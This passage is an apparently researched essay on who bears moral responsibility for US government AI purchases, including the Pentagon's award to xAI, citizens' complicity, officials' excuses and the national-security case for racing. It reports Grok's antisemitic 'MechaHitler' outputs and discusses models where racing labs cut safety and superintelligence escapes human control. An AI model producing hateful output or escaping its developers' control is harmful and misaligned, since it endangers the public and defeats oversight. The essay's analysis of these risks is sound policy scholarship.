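Lawford-Smith sorts groups by how well organized they are. A group has moderate agency if it meets three conditions. It must have consistent goals, with procedures for changing them and for giving people roles. At least two people must intend those goals and procedures to guide what they do. Those people must also hold the roles the procedures assign. Strong agency also requires that the group can keep its beliefs consistent over time and reach conclusions that its members do not hold. A group has weak agency if people only loosely intend to do their part toward a shared end. Lawford-Smith thinks weak agency is too little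 to make a group's members culpable.

A government department easily meets the stronger conditions. It has defined jobs and rules for making decisions, and it can reject a product that most of its staff like. The citizens as a whole do not, partly because of how votes add up. Suppose that a country held three referendums on the labs and its voters fell into three equal blocs:

| | Is the danger serious? | If it is serious, should the government stop buying? | Should the government stop buying? |
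|---|---|---|---|
| First bloc | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second bloc | Yes | No | No |
| Third bloc | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc is consistent, but the results of the majority votes contradict each other, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Officials could remove the contradiction by overruling one of the votes, but then they would be making the decision. Lawford-Smith concludes that a state that regularly involved its citizens in decisions would either be unable to depart from majority opinion or fail to stay rational.

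Citizens also share too few goals for moderate agency. Most Americans may be jointly committed to the rule of law, but they are not jointly committed to buying Grok at $0.42 per agency. The more specific the goal, the fewer people hold it. Voters choose the people who will set the government's aims, but they don't settle most of those aims themselves. Taxpayers do even less, since they hand over money and the government decides how to use it.

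Lawford-Smith accepts that many citizens see themselves as contributing to a common project, which is close to what Kutz requires. But she thinks that millions of loosely connected people cannot weigh options and choose between them on moral grounds, and so do not form a group whose fault they could share.

Someone outside a group can still be complicit in what it does, like a shopkeeper who knowingly sells burglars a crowbar. Lawford-Smith answers that citizens are complicit only if they individually make a difference to what the state does, and one person's taxes are unlikely to affect which projects the government funds. She imagines a New Zealander who votes for the Green Party, supports it in public and canvasses for it. In her view, even he is not complicit in what the party does in office, because he does not by himself induce it to do anything.

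This is hard to accept as a general rule. If a thousand people each give a dollar to hire a killer who charges $900, no single dollar is needed, but all the donors are complicit. Lawford-Smith could say that the donors have organized around a specific wrong, whereas taxpayers have not. That is a good answer for most taxpayers, but it is less convincing for people who campaign together to get the government to fund the labs, because they have also organized around a specific aim.

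### How much control voters have

Lawford-Smith and Stephanie Collins, another philosopher who works on group responsibility, disagree about whether the voters of a democracy are part of the state, so their paper *We the People* sets out both cases. The case for including voters is that they have "editorial" control. Officials try to avoid what voters would punish, just as reporters write with their editor in mind even if she rarely rewrites an article. The case against is that this control is too indirect, and that officials may misread what voters want.

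The two philosophers agree that the answer depends on how much discretion officials have and how far citizens reason with one another instead of only casting votes. Both count Swiss voters as part of the Swiss state. Switzerland holds referendums and elections every three months, and in the assembly of the canton of Glarus, one very good speech by a citizen substantially improves the chances of a challenge to the authorities.

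Collins and Lawford-Smith designed this test for whole states. If it also works for a single policy, the Pentagon agreements look like the work of officials alone. The Pentagon used a type of contract that is exempt from most procurement rules, and Hegseth imposed the any-lawful-use term by order. The public learned much of what the agreements contained only after The Intercept sued, so voters had no chance to edit those terms before then. The OneGov deals are less clear, because GSA announced them and published the prices.

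Pasternak thinks that Lawford-Smith makes membership too demanding, because a state's members could include both a core of people who make its decisions and a periphery of citizens who obey its laws and help to maintain it. Lawford-Smith counts a post-office clerk, who decides nothing, as part of the state because the clerk helps to carry out its decisions. Pasternak points out that taxpayers do something similar. Lawford-Smith replies that the clerk, unlike the taxpayer, chose to join.

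### Coercion and the lack of an exit

That answer has two supports. The state takes tax under threat of penalty, and citizens cannot leave the arrangement at a reasonable cost.

A man who hands his wallet to a mugger is not to blame for the gun the mugger buys with the money. If tax is similar, a citizen who pays it does not freely contribute to the government's AI contracts. *Participation in and responsibility for state injustices* (2014) makes the related point that some tests of citizens' responsibility give too little weight to the state's power to coerce them. It still holds that citizens can be partly responsible, and it bases its own test on Kutz's idea of participation.

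Pasternak replies that people can do willingly what they would also be forced to do. The law threatens to punish parents who starve their children, but most parents would feed them anyway. As Collins explains in her review *Avia Pasternak, Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, Pasternak counts participation as genuine if a person takes part although she could refuse without unreasonable hardship, or if refusing would bring such hardship but she would take part even if it did not.

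Few people would give the government as much if tax were optional, but many might want a system that makes everyone pay, themselves included, because they value what it provides and don't trust their neighbors to contribute. Coercion is a good excuse for someone who pays only because of the threat, but a weak one for someone who would vote to keep the threat. It also doesn't excuse anything beyond paying the tax. No American has to vote or campaign, so a voter who chose the administration because of the AI deals would need Lawford-Smith's main argument to avoid responsibility.

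The lack of an exit is a broader excuse, because it applies to citizenship as a whole. Someone who emigrates may lose her job and be separated from her family, and another country has to let her in. The United States taxes its citizens even when they live abroad, so an American might also have to give up her citizenship to stop paying. She would then live under another government that might also buy from OpenAI, as Britain's does. David Hume discussed the claim that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

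Pasternak doesn't think the option of leaving is the right test. Many people identify with a state they cannot leave. When the American government separated migrant children from their parents in 2018, some Americans felt ashamed and even guilty. She thinks these feelings may reflect a real connection to the state. But shame is weak evidence of having taken part, since people can be ashamed of a brother's crimes without having helped him.

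The contrast between employees and citizens is also less sharp than Lawford-Smith needs it to be. An immigrant who takes the oath of citizenship has volunteered, while a clerk in a town with one large employer may have had little choice about her job. Lawford-Smith could reply that the immigrant still has no role in running the state, but the case would then depend on the main argument, with the lack of an exit only supporting it.

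### Facts, words and money

Whether most citizens take part willingly is a question of fact. Pasternak infers from surveys of how attached people feel to their country that willing participation is very common in democracies. Collins doubts that the surveys show this, because people can feel strongly attached to a country and still regard the attachment as a fate they have to accept. She would like to see surveys that test for willing participation directly. Pasternak herself is skeptical of a survey in which 100% of Qataris saw themselves as part of their country. She also accepts that many members of national minorities, such as Scots and Catalans, and of oppressed minorities, such as African Americans, do not take part willingly.

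A survey would also have to allow for conditional support. Someone might willingly support a state that buys AI for logistics, but not one that uses it to spy on its own people.

Collins and Lawford-Smith disagree about who belongs to the state, and they describe their disagreement as "largely conceptual, rather than empirical". Better data would not settle it, because they could agree on how often officials give way to public opinion and still disagree about whether giving way makes voters part of the state.

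Some of the dispute with Stilz and Pasternak comes from the two meanings of "responsible". Collins and Lawford-Smith, in *Responsibility for States' Actions*, use the word for both blame and the duty to put something right. They think it is "fairly settled" that citizens have some obligation to remedy their state's wrongs. Stilz finds it hard to make sense of a whole citizenry being culpable and prefers to ask what each person did. Lawford-Smith can therefore agree with Stilz and Pasternak that citizens owe something and still deny that citizens are to blame.

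They do disagree about why citizens owe it. Stilz thinks a state that protects people's rights acts with their authority. Lawford-Smith replies that nobody commissions a government alone, so no individual is responsible on that ground. That doesn't seem to follow, because if forty neighbors hire a builder together, each owes part of the bill even though none hired him alone.

People who agree about blame can still disagree about who should pay. Suppose an AI agent run by a US agency broke into hospital networks abroad and the government owed $340 million, about a dollar per American. The officials at fault could not raise that much. Pasternak would divide the cost according to blame if that were practical, then consider other grounds, such as who benefited. If those did not settle the matter, she would divide it equally among willing citizens. She argues that people who act together give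 up full control over the result and accept a share of the consequences, good or bad. Collins objects that people usually act together to gain control over something they could not manage alone. If officials then escape that control, it is less obvious that everyone else should pay.

In *Distributing States' Duties*, Collins (2016) proposes charging those responsible first, then using benefit, association or capacity to "top up" the shortfall. In the hospital case, richer taxpayers could therefore pay more. She adds in her review that the burden is almost never equal in practice, because spending cuts hurt people who depend on public services and government borrowing can raise interest rates for people who need loans.

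Pasternak (2021) argues that when a highly authoritarian state owes compensation, other countries should "pierce the veil of the state" and collect it from the people who share the blame. Collins asks why they should not do the same in democracies, where it ought to be easier.

### What remains of the charge over the AI deals

If Lawford-Smith is right, none of the five adults in the earlier table is to blame for the deals as a citizen or taxpayer, not even the voter who favors them. A protester would be correct to say that the government is not acting in her name, and so would a neighbor who supports the deals. People could still be responsible for their private acts. A donor whose money changed the government's policy could be complicit even on Lawford-Smith's strict test, and an investor who kept a lab in business might be directly responsible for that.

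Citizens could still have a duty to help make the race safer. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that people who take part in social processes that produce injustice share responsibility for changing them, even if they are not to blame. Drunk drivers are to blame for the deaths they cause, but few people think they alone should pay to make the roads safer.

Most of the blame for the purchases would move to the officials who negotiated and approved them, and a little would go to every other government employee. Oddly, a nurse at a Veterans Affairs hospital would share some fault for the Pentagon's AI agreements, while a nurse at a private hospital would not, although neither has any say over them. The Veterans Affairs nurse's share would be tiny, because Lawford-Smith ties fault to a person's role and influence. In *What's wrong with collective punishment?* (2018), Lawford-Smith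 defends punishing a group as long as its members bear the punishment in their role as members. Taking away an office's power to sign AI contracts might qualify.

Officials may have good excuses too, in which case it could be that nobody is very much to blame for a serious wrong. Collins and Lawford-Smith call this a "culpability gap" and think it makes a duty of repair for citizens more plausible.

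The labs would keep whatever fault they have for racing, and they might also share the government's. Collins and Lawford-Smith are intrigued by the idea that responsibility for what a state does depends on influence over its government, whatever the source of that influence. They suggest that the media owner Rupert Murdoch might then be "a major member of many states". The four labs agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and to send staff to its exercises, so on this view they could be partly responsible for the government's decision to buy from them.

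## What the officials who sign the deals answer for

Even if the government bears most of the blame for buying from frontier AI labs, it can be hard to say which officials are to blame. A defense secretary may set a policy without reading any of the contracts, and the person who signs a contract may have had no say in choosing the company, so each can truthfully point to the other's part in the decision. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

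### Bosses, organizations and individuals

Thompson rejects two common ways of dealing with the problem. The first is the hierarchical model, in which the person at the top of the chain of authority answers for the result. His main objection, according to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on the article, is that superiors have limited control over the people who act for them. In a later article, *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson adds that a leader who "takes responsibility" usually suffers few consequences and often cuts short the search for anyone else responsible. For example, if a defense secretary publicly took the blame for a faulty chatbot, reporters might never ask who had read the test results.

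Under the collective model, the organization bears the blame. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, does not object to fining or condemning an organization but thinks it is a mistake to stop there, because every member is then equally to blame or equally excused. An analyst who warned against a product would be in the same position as the manager who ignored her.

Thompson prefers a personal model, on which an official is morally responsible for an outcome insofar as:

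1. something she did, or failed to do, was a cause of it; and
2. she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

The causal test is deliberately weak. An official meets it if the outcome would not have happened without her, even if she wasn't the main cause and the same is true of many other people. Thompson adjusts the test for cases where several people acted but one person's act would have been enough. If either of two officials can approve a purchase and both do, each is a cause, because the purchase would have needed her approval if the other had not approved it.

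The second test allows for degrees of responsibility. Dobel (1988), in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of Thompson's book on political ethics, notes that people who fight a policy are less responsible for it than people who push it, and that officials with more knowledge or power are more responsible than those with less. The Veterans Affairs nurse, who carried a tiny share of fault on Lawford-Smith's view, has none on Thompson's, because nothing she did helped bring about the Pentagon's agreements.

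Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. We may be able to name the people who skipped a safety check on an oil well even if we can't name anyone who caused "the environmental harm" of the spill. Similarly, no official caused the AI race, but someone decided to give xAI one of the four Pentagon agreements, and someone decided what the company had to show before getting it.

### Who could have stopped a purchase

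An AI purchase passes through several offices, and the people in each can do something to stop it or change it:

| Who | What they decide | What they could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Political head, such as the defense secretary | Strategy and standard terms | Exclude a supplier, or require safety tests before any award |
| Program office, such as the CDAO | Which labs to use, and for what | Leave a lab out, or wait for test results |
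| Agreements officer | Whether to commit the government by signing | Send the file back, tie payments to tests, or decline to sign |
| Testing and responsible-AI staff | Whether to recommend a model for use | Report failures and advise against deployment |
| Ordering agency | Whether to use a deal that another office negotiated | Order nothing, or run a small trial |

An agreements officer has written authority to sign other transaction agreements and can insist on better terms, but she can't set the department's AI policy. If she refuses to sign, her superiors may find a colleague who will.

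Terms can also change before anyone signs. The Intercept obtained drafts that included a request for OpenAI's model to refuse less often, and that request apparently changed before the signing.

### The award to xAI

In early July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". The Pentagon announced xAI's award on July 14. Task & Purpose reported that Grok still appeared to be using the name that afternoon.

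The choice of xAI surprised Glenn Parham, who had worked on the program as a technical lead at the CDAO. According to NBC News' *Musk's xAI was a late addition*, he said the office had not held talks with xAI by the time he left in March. Planning for the program had begun the previous October, under President Biden. Each agreement guaranteed its lab at least $2 million.

Some officials already had doubts about Grok. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relies mostly on unnamed sources, reported that the CDAO had declined to use it during the Biden administration, partly because xAI had not tried hard enough to find weaknesses by attacking its own model. The National Security Agency reviewed several models in November 2024 and found security problems with Grok that it did not find with others, including Claude. Those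 findings made some parts of the Pentagon wary of Grok.

After the award, the Pentagon told NBC News that several frontier models had produced questionable outputs, but that the risks did not justify excluding any of them from its prototyping. Each lab would need authorization before its models could run on government networks. Parham said that authorization had taken Anthropic and OpenAI more than a year.

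DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports how a defense official responded when asked what testing the CDAO had done before it chose the four labs. The official said the department would "assess both the opportunities and risks" during prototyping and was "exercising risk management practices", but declined to answer follow-up questions.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of the CDAO. He told DefenseScoop that the official should simply have said the office would work closely with the companies on testing. He also wanted to know whether the labs had handed over their model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, because with them the government could examine the models much more thoroughly. Anthropic said it does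 not share its weights. Shanahan was happy for staff to experiment, but he thought operational use required both the companies' test results and the government's own.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought the Pentagon had made the awards too quickly for proper testing, and pointed out that it had recently halved its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. She blamed Grok's outburst on a change xAI had made to the model's standing instructions, which showed how easily a company could push a model toward a particular view.

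A group of members of Congress led by Representative Laura Friedman also asked whether Elon Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" the Pentagon's version of Grok, and whether the department had audited it (Jewish Insider, *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown*, 2025). In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked how the Pentagon planned to use Grok and who would be accountable for any operational or security failures (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"*, 2025). When DefenseScoop asked about Warren's letter, a spokesperson said only that the department "responds directly to the author", so any reply may have stayed private (DefenseScoop, *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*).

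The Pentagon's responsible-AI team, under Matthew Johnson, sent memos up the chain of command questioning whether Grok met government standards. Johnson stepped down in February 2026, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought, according to The Wall Street Journal's sources. A Pentagon spokesman said the department was "excited" to have xAI and would deploy Grok on GenAI.mil soon.

In a letter published on March 15, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the department had tested Grok at all and whether it had dealt with the concerns of Johnson and the other agencies (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The department had reportedly already agreed to use Grok in classified systems. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) lists SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, among seven firms whose systems the Pentagon said on May 1 it would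 use on classified networks.

At GSA, too, staff objections after Grok's antisemitic posts seem to have halted an early deal for the model, according to *US government agency drops Grok after MechaHitler backlash, report says*. GSA signed a deal anyway that September. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran its purchasing arm, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) that wide access to advanced models was "essential" to an efficient government. A GSA team later sent the agency's leaders a report on Grok's safety failures. Gruenbaum told The Wall Street Journal that GSA had followed its established procedures. As of February 2026, Grok was still missing from USAi, GSA's platform for trying out models, though the site displayed xAI's logo.

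### Testing the excuses

Officials criticized for a decision often say they had no choice. Thompson thinks they usually mean that they did not choose the options in front of them. He compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship, but still makes a choice. In Thompson's modern example, regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have made the companies spend more on safety. Likewise, an agreements officer with orders to buy frontier AI could not cancel the program, but she could have asked for a testing schedule before the first payment.

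Officials who disobey can be punished. Dobel mentions Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force budget analyst who was harassed and transferred for exposing cost overruns on the C-5A transport plane. The threat of such treatment partly excuses junior staff who keep quiet. It does not excuse Hegseth, who gave the orders and whose break with Anthropic in 2026 shows that he was able to drop a supplier.

"It wasn't my job" can be a good excuse. A lawyer who checked only the patent clauses of the xAI agreement need not answer for Grok's politics. But an adviser who recommended xAI can't pass all the blame to the superior who agreed. Her share of the blame depends on how much influence she had, according to Wikisum's summary of Thompson's view.

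Ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Thompson holds that an official can be responsible without having foreseen the exact failure, as long as she should have known that failures of that kind were likely. Nobody at the CDAO could plausibly claim to have missed the MechaHitler posts, and the Pentagon treated them as a known risk in its statement. It is less clear whether the people who approved the award also knew about the NSA's review.

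The last excuse is that someone else would have signed, which is often true in a large organization. Thompson objects that if this excuses one official, it also excuses every replacement, so nobody is responsible. He makes some allowance for an official who stays because her successor would do worse. According to Wikisum, his example is Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer who kept his post for that reason. The strength of this excuse depends on what the official does in the job. Johnson could point to his team's memos, but an official who stays to prevent harm and then approves everything has no such defense.

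These verdicts mostly concern Grok's reliability and security, since Congress and the testing experts asked about those. The danger of the AI race is a separate issue, because officials could have tested Grok thoroughly for bias and leaks and still have helped a lab compete. If contributing to the race is wrong, officials must answer for all four awards, including those to labs with better safety records than xAI. Ignorance is a somewhat better excuse here, because the size of the risk is so uncertain, but it does not fully excuse officials whose contracts asked the labs to forecast the dangers of their own next models.

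### Duty, role and dirty hands

An excuse admits that the act was wrong, but officials can also argue that they were right to sign because equipping the armed forces is their duty. In The Hill's *xAI scores Pentagon contract*, Doug Matty, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that AI was transforming the department's ability to "support our warfighters". A department that waited for a flawless model would never buy one, and officials cannot learn how a model handles military work without trying it. Even Khlaaf accepts that some experimental contracts need no formal testing. But she denies that this one was harmless, because outsiders might extract military data that the Pentagon had used to train the model.

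Officials also have a public mandate, which the labs lack, as Hegseth argued in the dispute with Anthropic. This is a good reason for the government to decide what the military buys, but it doesn't show that the government decided well. Officials are still at fault if they sign a deal without looking at the relevant evidence.

Civil servants can make a weaker version of the same argument, since they carry out a policy that other people have a mandate to make. In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Applbaum considers how far a role can justify what someone does, using the example of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI and later guillotined him. Sanson could say that he was only practicing his profession. Applbaum replies that an act's ordinary description remains true even when it also has a professional one. An executioner still kills people,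 and they are entitled to a better reason than that it is his job. An agreements officer who "executes an award" may likewise be helping a company to endanger people.

Still, if every contracting official blocked the purchases she disliked, unelected staff would be making defense policy. Dobel contrasts Thompson with John Burke, a more traditional writer on bureaucracy, who wants officials in doubt to ask their political superiors for clearer instructions. That is a sensible first step for an agreements officer, and it would leave a record of who decided what. Thompson asks for more. He thinks officials who know of a wrong but cannot stop it should try to persuade others to stop it.

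Michael Walzer's 1973 essay on dirty hands describes a different possibility, in which an official does the right thing and is guilty anyway. In one of his examples, a decent candidate can win only by promising school-construction contracts to a corrupt political boss. Walzer thinks it may be right to make the deal, but that a good man would feel guilty afterward, and that his guilt is how voters can tell he is not simply corrupt. An official who believes the labs are endangering everyone, but that the country would be in greater danger without their models, might be in this position. On Walzer's view, she should sign, but she shouldn't tell herself there was nothing wrong with it.

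The argument only works if officials could not have got the same result in a less objectionable way. That is hard to show for the xAI award, because the Pentagon also had agreements with three other labs, each with the same spending ceiling. The Pentagon's best reply is that having more suppliers makes it less dependent on any one of them, and the break with Anthropic the following year gave that reply some support. Officials had also found Grok good at imitating an enemy in war games, according to The Wall Street Journal's sources. These are reasons to include xAI at some point, but they don't explain why the award could not wait until someone had tested the model.

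Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, complains that writers on such dilemmas usually imagine a leader who gathers the facts and decides alone. In a large department, the secretary may never see an analyst's warnings, and the analyst may never see the contract. In that case, nobody feels guilty, because each official faced only part of the choice.

### Naming someone in advance

Thompson thinks that even after everyone has received a fair share of blame, the shares may add up to much less than the harm. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in this way. Thompson proposes appointing overseers before anything goes wrong to find faults in how an organization works and get them fixed. They need to know the organization well and be independent of the people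 they oversee.

The Pentagon's arrangements offered little independence. The CDAO made the four awards and also sets the department's AI standards, as Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) notes. An office under pressure to spread AI quickly has a reason to be lenient with the models it has chosen. Johnson's team knew about Grok's problems, but its memos did not stop Grok from being moved into classified systems.

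The Pentagon could instead name one official outside the CDAO who must approve each model's test results before the department uses the model. This would answer Warren's question about who is accountable. The official would need the power to block a model's use, since otherwise they would only take the blame for decisions they couldn't stop.

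## The case that national security justifies the spending

The most common defense of the AI contracts is that the government does nothing wrong by signing them. On this view, the United States needs the best AI because a hostile country would otherwise have it, and a government may accept some danger to protect its people from a greater one. If that is right, officials need no excuse for signing, and citizens share no blame for the contracts.

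### The government's argument

President Trump stated the main premise at the front of the White House report *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). He wrote that AI and similar technologies could "reshape the global balance of power" and that rivals were racing to exploit them. He concluded that it was "a national security imperative" for the United States to keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

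Hegseth applied this to the armed forces in a Department of War (2026) memorandum of January 9, which also ordered any-lawful-use terms. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins", and told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He told the CDAO to have the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this "a primary procurement criterion". He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

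Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but gave no estimate of either risk. He didn't define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean how closely a system pursues the aims its developers intended. He may have been thinking of a model that gives a commander bad advice rather than one that escapes human control.

In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American AI labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

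Put together, the argument runs:

1. A rival with better AI would gain decisive power over the United States.
2. The government has a duty to protect its citizens from that.
3. Buying from American labs helps to keep the country ahead.
4. No safer means would do as well.
5. The danger that the purchases add is smaller than the danger they avert.

*Conclusion (no wrong): the government is justified in buying, so citizens who vote and pay for the deals are not complicit in a wrong by the state.*

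Officials have focused on the need to stay ahead, but that alone doesn't justify the purchases. Even if the threat is real, the response could do more harm than the threat itself.

### Ordinary necessity and proportionality

An act passes the test of necessity if no less harmful act would achieve the same end. The United States has other ways to stay ahead of China, such as restricting exports of advanced chips, protecting the labs from spies, or buying AI only for defense. Bessent himself thought China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips.

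None of these is a complete substitute. Chip controls don't help a soldier whose enemy has better software, and they invite retaliation. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the latest American curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But if the controls are working, the United States has more time to test what it buys.

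Proportionality is a separate test of whether the harm an act risks is acceptable given the harm it prevents. Katzke and Futerman (2024) give an example of this weighing in *The Manhattan Trap*. Suppose American officials think that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would put human survival at stake. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, and that Chinese dominance would be just as bad as losing control. They will build it, because 10% is less than 20%.

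The result depends on treating domination and extinction as equally bad. Suppose instead that Chinese domination would be a quarter as bad as extinction, and that China's system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control. Holding off would then be as bad as a 6.5% chance of extinction, which is better than the 10% chance from going ahead. The two options are equally bad if domination is about 44% as bad as extinction. People can reasonably disagree about how bad domination would be, and those outside America might put the figure much lower.

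### Supreme emergency

Some acts, such as deliberately bombing civilians, seem wrong even when they would prevent more harm than they cause. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that even such bombing can be justified in a supreme emergency. His main case was Britain early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory looked close and bombing German cities was almost the only way to strike back. He thought the bombing had stopped being justified long before the Allies attacked Dresden.

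To meet Walzer's standard, a danger must be both imminent and of an exceptionally terrible kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. The prospect of losing an ordinary war is not enough.

The Pentagon can justify buying a chatbot that drafts memos without this doctrine. But if its purchases helped expose billions of people to a serious chance of death without their consent, it would need something like the doctrine, since ordinary military advantages don't seem enough to justify that risk.

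The danger from Chinese AI is hard to call imminent. U.S. officials say the United States is ahead, and a country many years behind in chips is not in the position of Germany in 1940. A defender of the spending could reply that AI progress might accelerate so suddenly that it would be too late to respond once the danger was obvious. Walzer gives this reply some support, because he thought nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency permanent and reluctantly accepted deterrence as a way to live with it. However, he also thought that states had to look for a way out of that condition.

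The nature of the danger is harder to judge. If superintelligence let China disable American nuclear weapons, the United States would be at China's mercy. That might pass Walzer's second test, although having the power to enslave a country is different from planning to do so. The cyberattacks that Bessent described are serious but fall far short of that test.

Even if both tests are met, a further problem remains. Walzer wanted to let a community save itself from destruction, but a race that might kill everyone could destroy that community along with the rest of the world. Katzke and Futerman recall the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. Compton, who was talking about the same enemy Walzer had in mind, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to "run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind".

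Other philosophers doubt that the exemption exists. Daniel Statman, in *Supreme Emergencies Revisited* (2006), and Christopher Toner, in *Just War and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* (2005), question whether a threat to a state can justify acts that a threat to a person cannot. A woman about to be murdered may not kill a bystander to save herself. C. A. J. Coady objects that Walzer favors states, since a persecuted minority or a rebel movement could make the same plea. Walzer answers that a political community preserves a way of life across generations, which gives its survival special value. If his critics are right, the security case must pass the ordinary tests of necessity and proportionality.

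### A two-state example

Defenders of the deals often say that China will build powerful AI whatever America does. A simple example shows when that would be a good reason to fund the labs. In it, each country must either hold back or fund faster AI development. The invented numbers below represent how good or bad each result would be for each country, with the American figure first.

| | China holds back | China funds |
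|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | −1, −1 | −13, −5 |
| **United States funds** | −5, −13 | −10, −10 |

If China holds back, the United States loses 1 by holding back and 5 by funding, so it should hold back. If China funds, the United States loses 13 by holding back and 10 by funding, so it should fund. Katzke and Futerman call this kind of situation a trust dilemma. With these numbers, the United States does better on average by holding back if there is more than a three in seven chance (about 43%) that China will too.

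Now suppose a country that funds alone also gains 6 points from winning. Its total rises from −5 to 1, which is better than the −1 it would get if both held back. Funding is now best whatever the rival does, so both countries fund and each ends up at −10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and any gain above 4 points would produce it.

This example shows that the security argument depends heavily on whether a country would be better off racing alone than if nobody raced. If not, good evidence that the other is holding back is enough for each government to hold back too. If so, an agreement would also need a penalty of more than 2 points for breaking it. Because the numbers are invented, they can't show what the United States should do.

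In either version, both countries prefer mutual restraint to a race. A government that could have got an enforceable agreement but didn't try would therefore find it hard to argue that the spending was necessary.

### Whether winning would pay

Katzke and Futerman think racing to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from the race supporters' own assumption that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that if this is true, a race is extremely dangerous, even for the leader.

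A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to attack the leader's data centers before that happened. The leader could avoid an attack if its rival hadn't noticed the stakes, but then there would be no need to race. It could try to hide the project, but a project that large would be hard to hide. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

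The leader would also have to control the superintelligence it built. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, and Katzke and Futerman think control would be most difficult during such rapid growth. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, so an American victory could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

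A defender of the Pentagon deals can answer that they do not amount to a race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. But if AI will not be decisive, falling behind would be a setback rather than a catastrophe, which makes it harder to justify a catastrophic risk. The defense works only if AI is powerful enough that losing the lead would be terrible, but not so powerful that the race itself is likely to end in war or loss of control.

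*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 article by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes how competition can make developers less careful even if none of them wants a disaster. In their model, several teams race to build powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, but more safety slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level.

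The teams also differ from one another in how much they mind losing. The model measures this as enmity, which is 0 if a rival's victory is as good as one's own and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows its own or anyone else's capability, each chooses:

**Safety = range of capability / (number of teams × enmity)**

If the formula gives more than 1, each team chooses full safety. The range of capability measures how much skill matters compared with reducing safety. If the range is 1 and enmity is 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With four teams, it is 75%. If enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both choose full safety and the risk disappears.

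In his memorandum, Hegseth encourages much of what makes a race dangerous in the model. He praised competition as "the engine of commercial AI leadership" and wrote as though a rival's success would be intolerable. However, the teams in the model cannot drop out or sign an agreement, so it can help explain why a race is dangerous but cannot show whether a country has to join one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect rivals to sabotage any country that tries to dominate the world with superintelligence, but they hope the threat of sabotage will stop countries from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

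"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence but supports using AI to keep the United States' economy and armed forces competitive. Someone who agreed with the paper could support the Pentagon's use of Claude or ChatGPT and still object to paying for a rush to build superintelligence.

Deterrence works only if each side knows what would provoke an attack, which is hard to know when a dangerous training run looks much like an ordinary one. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, argues that the plan would need changes before it could deter anyone reliably. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

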